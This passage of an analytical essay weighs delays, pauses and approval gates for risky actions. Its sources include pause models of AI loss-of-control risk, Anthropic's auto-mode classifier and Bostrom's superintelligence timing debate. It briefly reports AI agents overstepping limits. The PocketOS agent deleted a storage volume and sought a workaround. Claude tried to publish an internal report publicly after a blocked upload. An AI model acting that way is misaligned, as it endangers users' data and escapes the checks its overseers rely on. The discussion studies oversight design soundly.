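A larger possible loss lowers this threshold, and a delay that loses more of the value raises it. In the example, if the delay loses more than a third of the value, acting now is better even when the truth is certain to emerge. The formula also assumes that the action will still be available after the wait, which is not true of every deal.

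Waiting can also save proposals that look bad today. If the chance of harm in the example were 0.3, acting now would be worth −20, so an approver who had to answer immediately should refuse. Waiting would be worth 63 if it revealed whether the action would cause harm. A gate that allows only a final yes or no would lose this benefit.

The chance of learning, *q*, depends on what people do during the wait. Two days would probably have been enough at PocketOS if someone had received a message identifying the volume the agent was about to delete. Officials who spend six months rereading the treaty alongside the same AI forecast may learn almost nothing. They would raise *q* by commissioning a separate forecast or checking the first one's shorter-term predictions against events.

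### Speed limits

A company that bore all the consequences of its actions would often wait when waiting was worthwhile. A mandatory delay matters most when the company gets the gains and other people suffer much of the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should control such a company when the technology cannot be scaled back.

In one model, people learn about a technology by doing, as its use grows, and by waiting, as time passes. Learning by doing may expose many people to harm before anyone recognises it, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Learning can also require both, because a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. Utah's acne pilot uses both, since each of its first two stages requires a number of patients and a minimum number of weeks.

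The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a company might be allowed to operate in up to 100 clinics this month, and in 300 next month if few patients report problems. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax or penalty. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has.

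The company may know more than the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know how much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap still gives the best possible worst-case result. Suppose each extra clinic brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is not, but the company bears only 1 of that loss. Society wants to expand while the chance of harm is below 25%, and the company wants to expand while it is below 50%. If the company stops at 40 clinics when it could have opened 100, it must have seen bad news or want to learn more first. Society has even more to lose, so the regulator should be glad the company stopped. If the company reaches the cap, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen itself. No rule can guarantee a better result, because the company might have no extra information.

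Other rules can give the same guarantee, such as a cap combined with payments that reward the company for approaching it. But once such a rule is in force, the regulator has a reason to cancel the payments, because a company with bad news would then stop sooner. A company that expects the rules to change may also act differently to influence the new ones. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

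The result holds only if the company is at least as willing to take risks as society. If the company is more timid, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, its slowness no longer shows that society should want to slow down. The regulator must also be able to measure and enforce the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it. They say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

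A speed limit suits actions that can be done gradually. An agent can delete 1% of a company's old records this week and 5% next week, while people watch for complaints. A permanent treaty is either in force or not, so a speed limit would not help officials.

### Trying a small version first

Sometimes people can test an action on a small scale before they commit to it. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better AI. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies. A full deployment earns money immediately, but it ties the firm to a design that may capture only part of later improvements. A pilot earns nothing at first, but the firm learns how to use AI well and can still walk away.

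These are some of the values that Tewari calculates, with today's AI set at 1:

| Expected future AI | Share of the improvement a system installed now would capture | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Tewari chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the values don't estimate what real firms would earn. In the model, faster progress can be a reason to commit later. When an installed system captures only 20% of the improvement, raising the expected level of future AI from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying, 0.15 to the value of waiting and 0.61 to the value of the pilot. Greater uncertainty also favours the pilot and waiting, because the firm can decline to deploy if the future turns out badly.

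In this model, a pilot beats waiting only when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. For a gate, a pilot can also help by revealing whether the action is harmful. In the earlier example, suppose passive waiting has a 10% chance of revealing this, while a pilot costs 5 and has an 80% chance. Waiting is then worth about 57 and the pilot about 71, compared with 60 for acting now.

A gate can block an irreversible step while allowing a reversible trial. Before deleting a storage volume, an engineer can disconnect it for a week to see whether anything breaks, which is called a scream test. Trials are less reliable at revealing harms that appear only at full scale or after many years. A trial can also become hard to end. For example, ministries may come to depend on an AI system's software for enforcing a treaty before anyone has approved the treaty.

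### Danger that continues during a pause

A pause on new actions leaves existing systems running, and these may be dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI and separates it into two sources. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, and a pause stops it. State hazard comes from operating the current model, so it continues to accumulate every month during a pause.

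The benefit of a pause is the safety research done during it. Let *A* be the total hazard still to come, *m* the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* the hazard of running the current model for that month. For a short pause, the net reduction in hazard per month is

*v* = *mA* − *w*

A total hazard of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, *m* is about 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002 because the early model is relatively safe. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.117 of hazard. The benefit shrinks as the models get stronger and less of the danger lies ahead. After about month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. If the lab spends the pause serving customers instead of doing extra safety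 research, that point comes at month 14.8.

Gan took the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. The model therefore cannot show that a pause would achieve that reduction. It is more useful on timing, though that result also depends on what research can accomplish. In a version where safety research triples in productivity as models improve, but half of the early findings stop being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk after the pause from 30% to 27%.

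If safety research achieves nothing, a pause in this basic model only adds risk. But a pause can reduce risk if computing power keeps growing during it, because the lab can then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. This assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If moving faster also makes each step more dangerous, the pause could raise the probability of catastrophe.

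### A repair that had to wait

In 2021, a mandatory delay held up a repair to Compound, a lending service that runs as software on a blockchain, while it was already losing money. Holders of Compound's token, COMP, vote on changes, and approved changes take effect only after a delay. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the delay and explained that at least two days' warning would let users withdraw their money if the administrators turned malicious, but that honest administrators would be unable to react quickly to a critical bug. Compound's developers therefore added a "pause guardian" with the power to lock some functions.

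Compound's Proposal 62 passed unanimously and took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained a bug that paid some users far too much COMP, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. NewsBTC reported that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said no administrator could switch off the payments and any change needed a seven-day process. The guardian's powers evidently did not include stopping the payments.

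About 490,000 COMP, worth roughly $150 million, was at risk, according to CoinMarketCap. By 3 October, users had claimed 354,000 COMP and returned 117,000 of it. Compound's record shows that the repair, Proposal 64, passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change. By then, users had kept about 200,000 COMP, worth some $60 million at the time, according to Blockworks.

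The delay gave voters time to read Proposal 62, but nobody stopped the faulty code, and the same delay then held up the fix. Compound's community proposed a temporary halt to the payments, Proposal 63, but that also needed seven days, and they cancelled the proposal on 6 October. A gate should therefore apply different delays to starting something and to stopping it.

The power to pause a system instantly should still be narrow. Pausing rewards does little harm, because Compound can pay them later, but pausing withdrawals could keep people from their savings. Repairs also need review, since code written in a hurry may contain another bug. A reasonable rule would let one person pause rewards immediately, make the pause expire after a few days, and send the repair through the usual process. Similarly, a company could let any engineer revoke an AI agent's credentials but require two people to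 restore them.

### Handgun waiting periods

The best evidence on whether a short delay changes behaviour comes from US states that make people wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting a handgun. Anger and suicidal impulses often pass in that time. Buyers who change their minds can stay away, so those who want the gun must decide again to collect it after the wait.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states that changed their waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. It found 17% fewer gun homicides and 7–11% fewer gun suicides where there was a waiting period. It also studied the federal Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Those states had little choice, so their own crime trends are less likely to have prompted the change. Gun homicides again fell by 17%,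 and gun suicides by 6%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have switched weapons.

Later research casts doubt on the homicide result. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that gun homicides were 1% lower from the fifth year after a waiting-period law took effect. The 95% interval runs from 13% lower to 14% higher, so it excludes a 17% fall. The same analysis puts gun suicides 2% lower, with an interval from 9% lower to 6% higher.

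Other studies support an effect on suicide, though their estimates of its size vary. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, found a 12% reduction and no sign that people switched to other methods. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that handgun suicides in Wisconsin rose by about 30% after the state repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015. That estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and relies on comparisons with a handful of states. According to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a 5% reduction in gun suicides. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because buyers there could not easily avoid the wait.

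The same purchase can also involve an objection window. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the sale may go ahead by default if a federal background check is unfinished after three business days. The handgun waiting period gives the buyer time to reconsider, which can work even if no official does anything. The background check period instead gives the government time to look for a reason to refuse, so it can work only if officials act.

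A cooling-off period may help the person approving an AI agent's action, but time alone will not correct the agent's mistake. An agent that has wrongly identified a storage volume as part of the staging environment will probably make the same mistake two days later, unless someone gives it new information. But an official who feels pressed to sign a treaty at midnight, after a long argument with a persuasive AI system, may well decide differently the following week.

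### How long to wait

State waiting periods for guns range from 3 to 14 days. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* cites research in which waits of 2 to 7 days reduced gun deaths the most. A few days may be enough for an impulse to pass. Waits meant to find hidden flaws should last as long as the search is worth continuing.

In the earlier example, suppose that each week of delay reduces the action's value by 1%, and that each week of review has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful action that is still undetected. Let *u* be the chance that a harmful action is still undetected. Going ahead is then worth 90 − 30*u*, ignoring value already lost to delay. Another week of review gains about 3*u* and loses about 1% of 90 − 30*u*. The gain and loss are equal when *u* is about 0.27, after about 13 weeks. Waiting until then is worth about 72, compared with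 60 for acting immediately.

AI could change both rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less, with many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If it took a decade, a one-month wait would hold back as much progress as a ten-month wait does now.

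If AI makes the review ten times faster and also makes losses from delay accumulate ten times faster, the best wait in the example falls from 13 weeks to 9 days, and the plan is worth the same as before. If only the losses speed up, not waiting at all is better. The right length therefore depends on the slowest thing the approvers need to learn. An AI system might check a treaty's arithmetic in an hour, but it cannot make a drug's ten-year side effects appear any sooner, and a parliament may still need months to debate. The losses from delay are also hard to estimate for decisions this large, although Bostrom has tried.

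A rule can instead end the wait when people have learned enough, but the wait may then last far longer than planned. Gan considers a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, under which a lab has to slow down whenever its models are too dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the limit delays development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as that scenario assumes, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A fixed wait, by contrast, ends on schedule even if the research has not succeeded.

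### Short pauses that can be renewed

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a way to start a pause without knowing how long it should last. The country leading in AI would pause frontier development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause for another month, and later for longer, making each choice with up-to-date information and advice from better AI systems. A one-month pause is also much easier to agree to than one lasting decades, and the leading country might manage it alone without losing its lead.

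A waiting period could also apply to permanent settlements. MacAskill proposes that, once human-level AI exists and is aligned with human values, representatives of every country meet for a month to write a constitution covering matters such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month were too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process might take months or thousands of years, depending on how much reflection people needed.

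This would let the officials considering the permanent treaty sign a one-year version, an option their gate lacks, and see whether its forecasts and enforcement systems worked as promised. They would learn little in a year about forecasts that run centuries ahead, but they could find flaws in the drafting, and a mistake would be easier to correct.

A temporary treaty and a pause both expire unless renewed. When the treaty expires, the commitment ends, but when the pause expires, development resumes, so the default is the risky action. A one-month pause needs 11 renewals to last a year. If each has an independent 90% chance of success, the pause has a 31% chance of lasting that long. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will persuade leaders to reflect more, which would make later renewals more likely. Competition could make them less likely, since the AI Futures Project estimates that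 the nearest rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

MacAskill also warns of the opposite process, "lock-in escape velocity". A government that secures its power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. A temporary constitution could become permanent in the same way if the people it puts in charge also control its renewal. To prevent this, the countries would have to decide in advance who runs the next convention and which powers the interim government may not use. They would also need a way to switch off any enforcement system still running when the year ended.

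## Counting the benefits a gate gives up

The break-even calculations so far include only the good actions an approver blocks and the cost of reviewing. A gate also delays the good actions it lets through and discourages people from proposing others. Some of these losses are easy to measure, but others leave no record, so a company can lose a lot to a gate for years without noticing.

### Four kinds of loss

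The agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 proposals a year, 980 of them good and worth $100 each. The approver blocks 98 of the good ones and 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose also that each approved action loses 2% of its value by waiting a day, and that staff don't request another 150 good actions because they expect a refusal.

| Loss | Size in the example | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions blocked | 98 actions at $100 | $9,800 |
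| Good actions delayed | 882 actions losing $2 each | $1,764 |
| Attention spent on review | 1,000 reviews at $5 | $5,000 |
| Good actions never proposed | 150 actions at $100 | $15,000 |

The total is about $31,600. Since the gate stops 18 harmful actions, it is worth having only if a harmful action costs more than about $1,750. Counting only the blocks and the reviews gave a threshold of $820. (The new figure assumes that the fear of refusal doesn't discourage any harmful proposals.)

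A company can measure delays from its own timestamps and time its reviewers, but review time doesn't include the disruption to a reviewer's other work. The company can also list the actions it blocked, but not the ones nobody proposed, and those missing proposals can make a gate look better than it is. An engineer who has had three database migrations refused may stop asking, and the company will then see fewer refusals and conclude that the gate has become less of a burden.

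The losses also need different remedies. Hiring more approvers shortens the wait but doesn't stop a careful approver from misjudging good actions. A more accurate approver would wrongly block fewer actions, and would probably also bring back some of the missing proposals.

### A refusal has no outcome

Nobody sees what a refused action would have done, just as a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. In the example, 2 of the 884 approved actions were harmful, but the company can't apply that rate to the 116 refusals, because the approver refused them for looking worse. If it did, it would conclude that practically all 116 were good, when 18 were harmful. Assuming that every refusal was right would be a bigger mistake, because the other 98 were good. From the log alone, the company can tell only that between 0 and 116 of the blocks were wrong, and that it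 lost between $0 and $11,600 as a result.

Companies sometimes treat refusals as proof that a gate works, but some refusals may be mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a classifier denial since mid-May, and offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. Mistaken denials alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, as it did in Anthropic's March tests, a session of 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Readers can't tell which explanation is better without knowing how many of Gusto's denials were correct.

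### Estimating the hidden part

The most direct way to learn what a refused action would have done is to carry it out. A company can identify the refusals where it could tolerate even the worst outcome, then carry out a small random sample of those actions. Suppose all 116 refusals qualify, the company carries out 20, and 17 turn out to be good. That suggests about 99 of the 116 were wrongly blocked, with a 95% interval from about 72 to 112. If a harmful action costs $1,000, the three harmful ones cost $3,000 and the good ones earn $1,700, so the information costs the company $1,300. The sample has to be random because an engineer asked to pick 20 refusals would probably pick the most promising, and the company would then overestimate how many good actions it blocks.

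Independent experts can also judge the refusals again, with more time and better information than the approver had. It helps to mix in some approved proposals, so that the experts don't know which ones the approver turned down. They will make mistakes too, but a company can correct for these if it has measured the experts on planted proposals. Let *g* be the share of refusals that were really good, and suppose the experts pass a share *a* of good proposals and *h* of harmful ones. If they pass a share *s* of the refusals, then *s* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*h*, which gives

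*g* = (*s* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*)

If experts pass 90% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones, and they pass 81% of the proposals the gate refused, then 85% of the refused proposals were good. This correction is rough, because refused proposals tend to be harder to judge than planted ones. It fails completely when the experts can't tell good from harmful, since *a* then equals *h* and the formula divides by zero. A panel reconsidering a rejected permanent treaty may well be unable to tell.

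An easier method is to record the expected benefit of every refused action. The proposer states what the action would be worth, to whom and by when, and the approver estimates the chance that it is harmful. The company then multiplies each benefit by the chance that the action was not harmful and adds up the results to get a running estimate of the forgone benefit. Proposers will exaggerate, but they also make these forecasts for actions that go ahead, so the company can compare those forecasts with the results. If approved actions deliver 60% of what their proposers promised, the company can reduce the forecasts for refused actions by at least 40%. The record also gives approvers a reason to reconsider easy refusals. If someone refuses a migration worth $50,000, that figure is recorded next to their name, whereas previously only wrong approvals were recorded this way.

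Random release is too dangerous when a mistake would be ruinous. If one refusal in ten is harmful and a harmful action would cost $1 billion, then releasing a single refusal at random has an expected cost of $100 million. The company could release fewer, but with one release for every 1,000 refusals, each result has to represent 1,000 cases, and the estimate becomes too noisy to use. Results from low-stakes refusals are no substitute, because an approver who is far too strict about scratch files may be right about production databases. If an action could end civilisation, there might be nobody left to record the result. For a permanent treaty, officials have to rely on expert judgement and written forecasts, and they have no earlier treaties of the same kind to test either against.

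### What drug regulators should tolerate

Drug approval offers better numbers, because a clinical trial provides evidence about a drug before the regulator decides whether to approve it. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. By convention, trial designers give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the rate of wrong approvals that would do the least harm for each of 25 highly lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, that rate is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard rate. For prostate cancer, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard is too lax for that disease.

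Two of them had explained the method in an earlier working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). The method measures the harm from both errors on a scale where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. Wrongly approving a drug harms each patient by *c*₁ = 0.07, an estimate based on the adverse effects of medical treatment in the United States. Wrongly rejecting one harms each patient by *c*₂, the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, the method adds the number of deaths to the years of healthy life lost to disability, then divides the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it.

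The trial has costs of its own. If the drug is ineffective, the patients who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing, and if it is effective, every additional participant delays it for everyone else. Let *N* be the number of patients with the disease, *n* the number in each half of the trial, *α* the rate of wrong approvals and *β* the rate of wrong rejections. If half of all candidate drugs work, the expected cost is

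½*c*₁(*Nα* + *n*) + ½*Nc*₂(*β* + *γn*)

where *γ* is the share of the benefit lost to delay for each additional participant. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the trial size and pass mark that make this cost as small as possible:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best rate of wrong approvals | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
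| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

After the trial, the regulator should approve the drug if the chance that it works is greater than *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is about 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. People who are dying and have no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. All six trial designs would also reject fewer than 2% of effective drugs, whereas conventional trials often allow 20%.

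The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would put the best rate for pancreatic cancer at about 4% instead of 28%. A lower standard might reduce the share that work, by encouraging companies to submit weaker drugs. The calculation also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although some cancer drugs are much harsher than the average treatment. The ranking of the diseases is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

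The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what people had reason to believe beforehand. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft's first approach to trial design is still to calibrate the trial to its rate of wrong approvals.

A company that applies the same strictness to everything its agents do is like a drug regulator that requires the same strength of evidence for every disease. An approver should accept weaker evidence for an emergency patch to a hospital system under attack than for a cleanup of old files, because wrongly refusing the patch does more harm. But a regulator can withdraw a drug that turns out badly, whereas an irreversible action can't be undone, so the approver should give more weight to wrong approvals than these drug-approval calculations do.

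### Do coding agents get more done without prompts?

When nobody proposes an action, there is no refusal to sample or judge again. A company can detect these missing actions only by comparing what people achieve with and without a gate. Anthropic reports that among Teams and Enterprise adopters, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (requests to merge a finished change into a program's shared code).

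Wrongly refused actions could explain only a little of such a gap, since users approve 97% of permission prompts. If the gain is real, it must come mostly from agents waiting less, users having fewer prompts to attend to, and people assigning tasks they would not have given to an agent that kept stopping. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Few people would set up such work if someone had to stay awake to approve each command.

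However, these users chose auto mode themselves, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups. Suppose heavy users of coding agents ship 10 pull requests a month and everyone else ships 6, whichever mode they use. If heavy users make up 75% of the people in auto mode but only 30% of the people outside it, auto mode users would average 9 pull requests and the others 7.2, a 25% difference even though auto mode has no effect.

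The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of value. People may split their work into smaller pieces, or produce more changes that somebody else has to check. At Nuro and Adobe, engineers still review the agents' finished work, so some of the attention they save on prompts may go to that review instead.

A better test became possible in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on Team plans but left it optional for Enterprise customers. If output rose more on Team plans than on Enterprise plans after 14 August, people's own choice of mode would be a less likely explanation. Assigning the default at random would be the cleanest test.

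### When a wrong block costs one retry

A refusal does less damage if the agent can do the job another way. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a wrong block therefore leads to a single retry, and that the agent usually finds an alternative.

A gate can be worth considerably more when the agent can find substitutes for wrongly blocked actions. Suppose a wrongly blocked action is worth $100, the agent finds an equally good substitute 90% of the time, and the extra attempt costs $2. The average loss from a wrong block falls from $100 to about $12. In the running example, counting only blocks and reviews, the gate becomes worth having once a harmful action costs more than about $340, instead of $820. Cheap retries also allow a stricter classifier, because each additional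 wrong block does little harm.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is present. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 safe actions. Anthropic's fast filter on its own, which blocks 8.5%, would reach 20 after about 235, so a long overnight task might never finish.

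An agent's second approach to a job can also be worse than its first. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier caught it. The PocketOS agent also looked for a workaround when it hit an obstacle, and nothing stopped it. A retry is safe only if the gate checks the new action as carefully as the old one.

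Some actions have no substitute. An agent that isn't allowed to delete old files can archive them instead, but governments that wrongly reject a peace settlement may have no other way to prevent war.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The largest benefits a gate could hold back may be those of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that critics of rapid AI development leave out the harm done by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

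The simplest version of the argument compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

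(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Launching later may be better than either option, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, while the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy:

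| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, either because safety research moves fast enough to remove most of the danger within a few years, or because it moves so slowly that another year of waiting would be expected to save fewer people than would die in that time. Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

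The mathematics gives an exact stopping point. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 50% a year, launching at the best time leaves about a 3% chance that everyone dies. If it falls by 10% a year, the chance is about 19%.

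Bostrom varies the assumptions to see how they change the best wait before launch. The best wait is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. It rises to 11.3 years if people also discount the future by 3% a year, because the centuries they might gain then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 8.4 years.

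Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The gate would apply to deployment more than to research. Bostrom warns that such a pause might never end, because people can keep deciding "not today" without ever choosing to refuse permanently.

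### The 2003 argument for patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses at least ten trillion potential human lives. Bostrom nevertheless argues that safety matters far more than speed. An existential catastrophe would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential, while a delay would only shorten the time available. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even 10 million years is less than 1% of that time. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

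The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. The 2003 calculation includes everyone who might ever live. The 2026 model takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only people who are already alive, and they would die long before a 10-million-year delay ended. The 2003 paper had already noted that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed. An approver who wants to know how much benefit a delay gives up must first decide how much future people matter, and that decision can change the best delay from months to millions of years.

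### Objections to the 2026 model

Some critics question the numbers rather than the moral view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter doubted that everyone would receive the life-extending treatments. If only one person in ten benefited, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would drop from 97% to 77%.

Others pointed to safer ways of extending life, such as ordinary medical research or cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but said that longevity research has been slow and that very few people choose cryonics. In the paper, he also considers a sharp fall in death rates before the launch. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait could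 do less harm than a 10-year wait would now. But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so we can't tell from his model how much that possibility should affect the decision today.

Other objections concern what people want. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people's preferences differ a good deal from the single-minded concern with their own well-being that the model assumes. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question crazy rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects that readers will take Bostrom's paper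 as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can always answer that it only explored one moral view.

Bostrom gave roughly that answer to similar criticism in the online discussion. He wrote that the person-affecting view is not necessarily the right one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. On who decides, he replied that a patient makes the final choice about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what an official should do with the result, since the people who would bear the risk of a launch would not be the ones approving it.

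The most uncomfortable objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that the simple calculation would then justify killing 97% of people for certain if that gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find this horrifying. The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, but a failed launch would leave nobody.

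Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. The later models include other considerations, such as the possibility that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The killing would leave some people with vastly more than others, and many people would object to that even if everyone had faced the same odds.

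The first reply is correct, but it implies that life expectancy alone cannot tell an approver what to do. The commenter also noted that the problem remains at lower risks. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is still when the risk is 32%. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is harder to apply to someone who approves a launch, since that person does more than stand aside. The two cases do differ in inequality, but that difference only makes the killing look worse and gives no reason to accept the gamble.

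Another calculation from the discussion shows that the timing model's results depend heavily on leaving future people out entirely. A commenter rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live for about 1,000 years on average. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any case in Bostrom's basic table, and every wait grew by at least four years.

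## Whether refusing is the cautious choice

A default-deny gate treats inaction as the safe choice when an approver is unsure. Critics can object that this builds in status-quo bias, a preference for the present situation that is stronger than its merits justify. The approver examines the proposed action for dangers but doesn't have to examine the present situation. Refusing is also easier than approving, because an approver can refuse by not answering.

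Approvers may have good reasons to favour the existing state. The objection holds only if they favour it more than those reasons justify.

### Two biases that favour refusal

In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting money and choosing among four investments. Some read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that switching would cost almost nothing. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports that an investment became much more popular when people were told they already held it. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original questions in two experiments, with 311 and 316 people in the United States, and found a bias toward the existing option in three.

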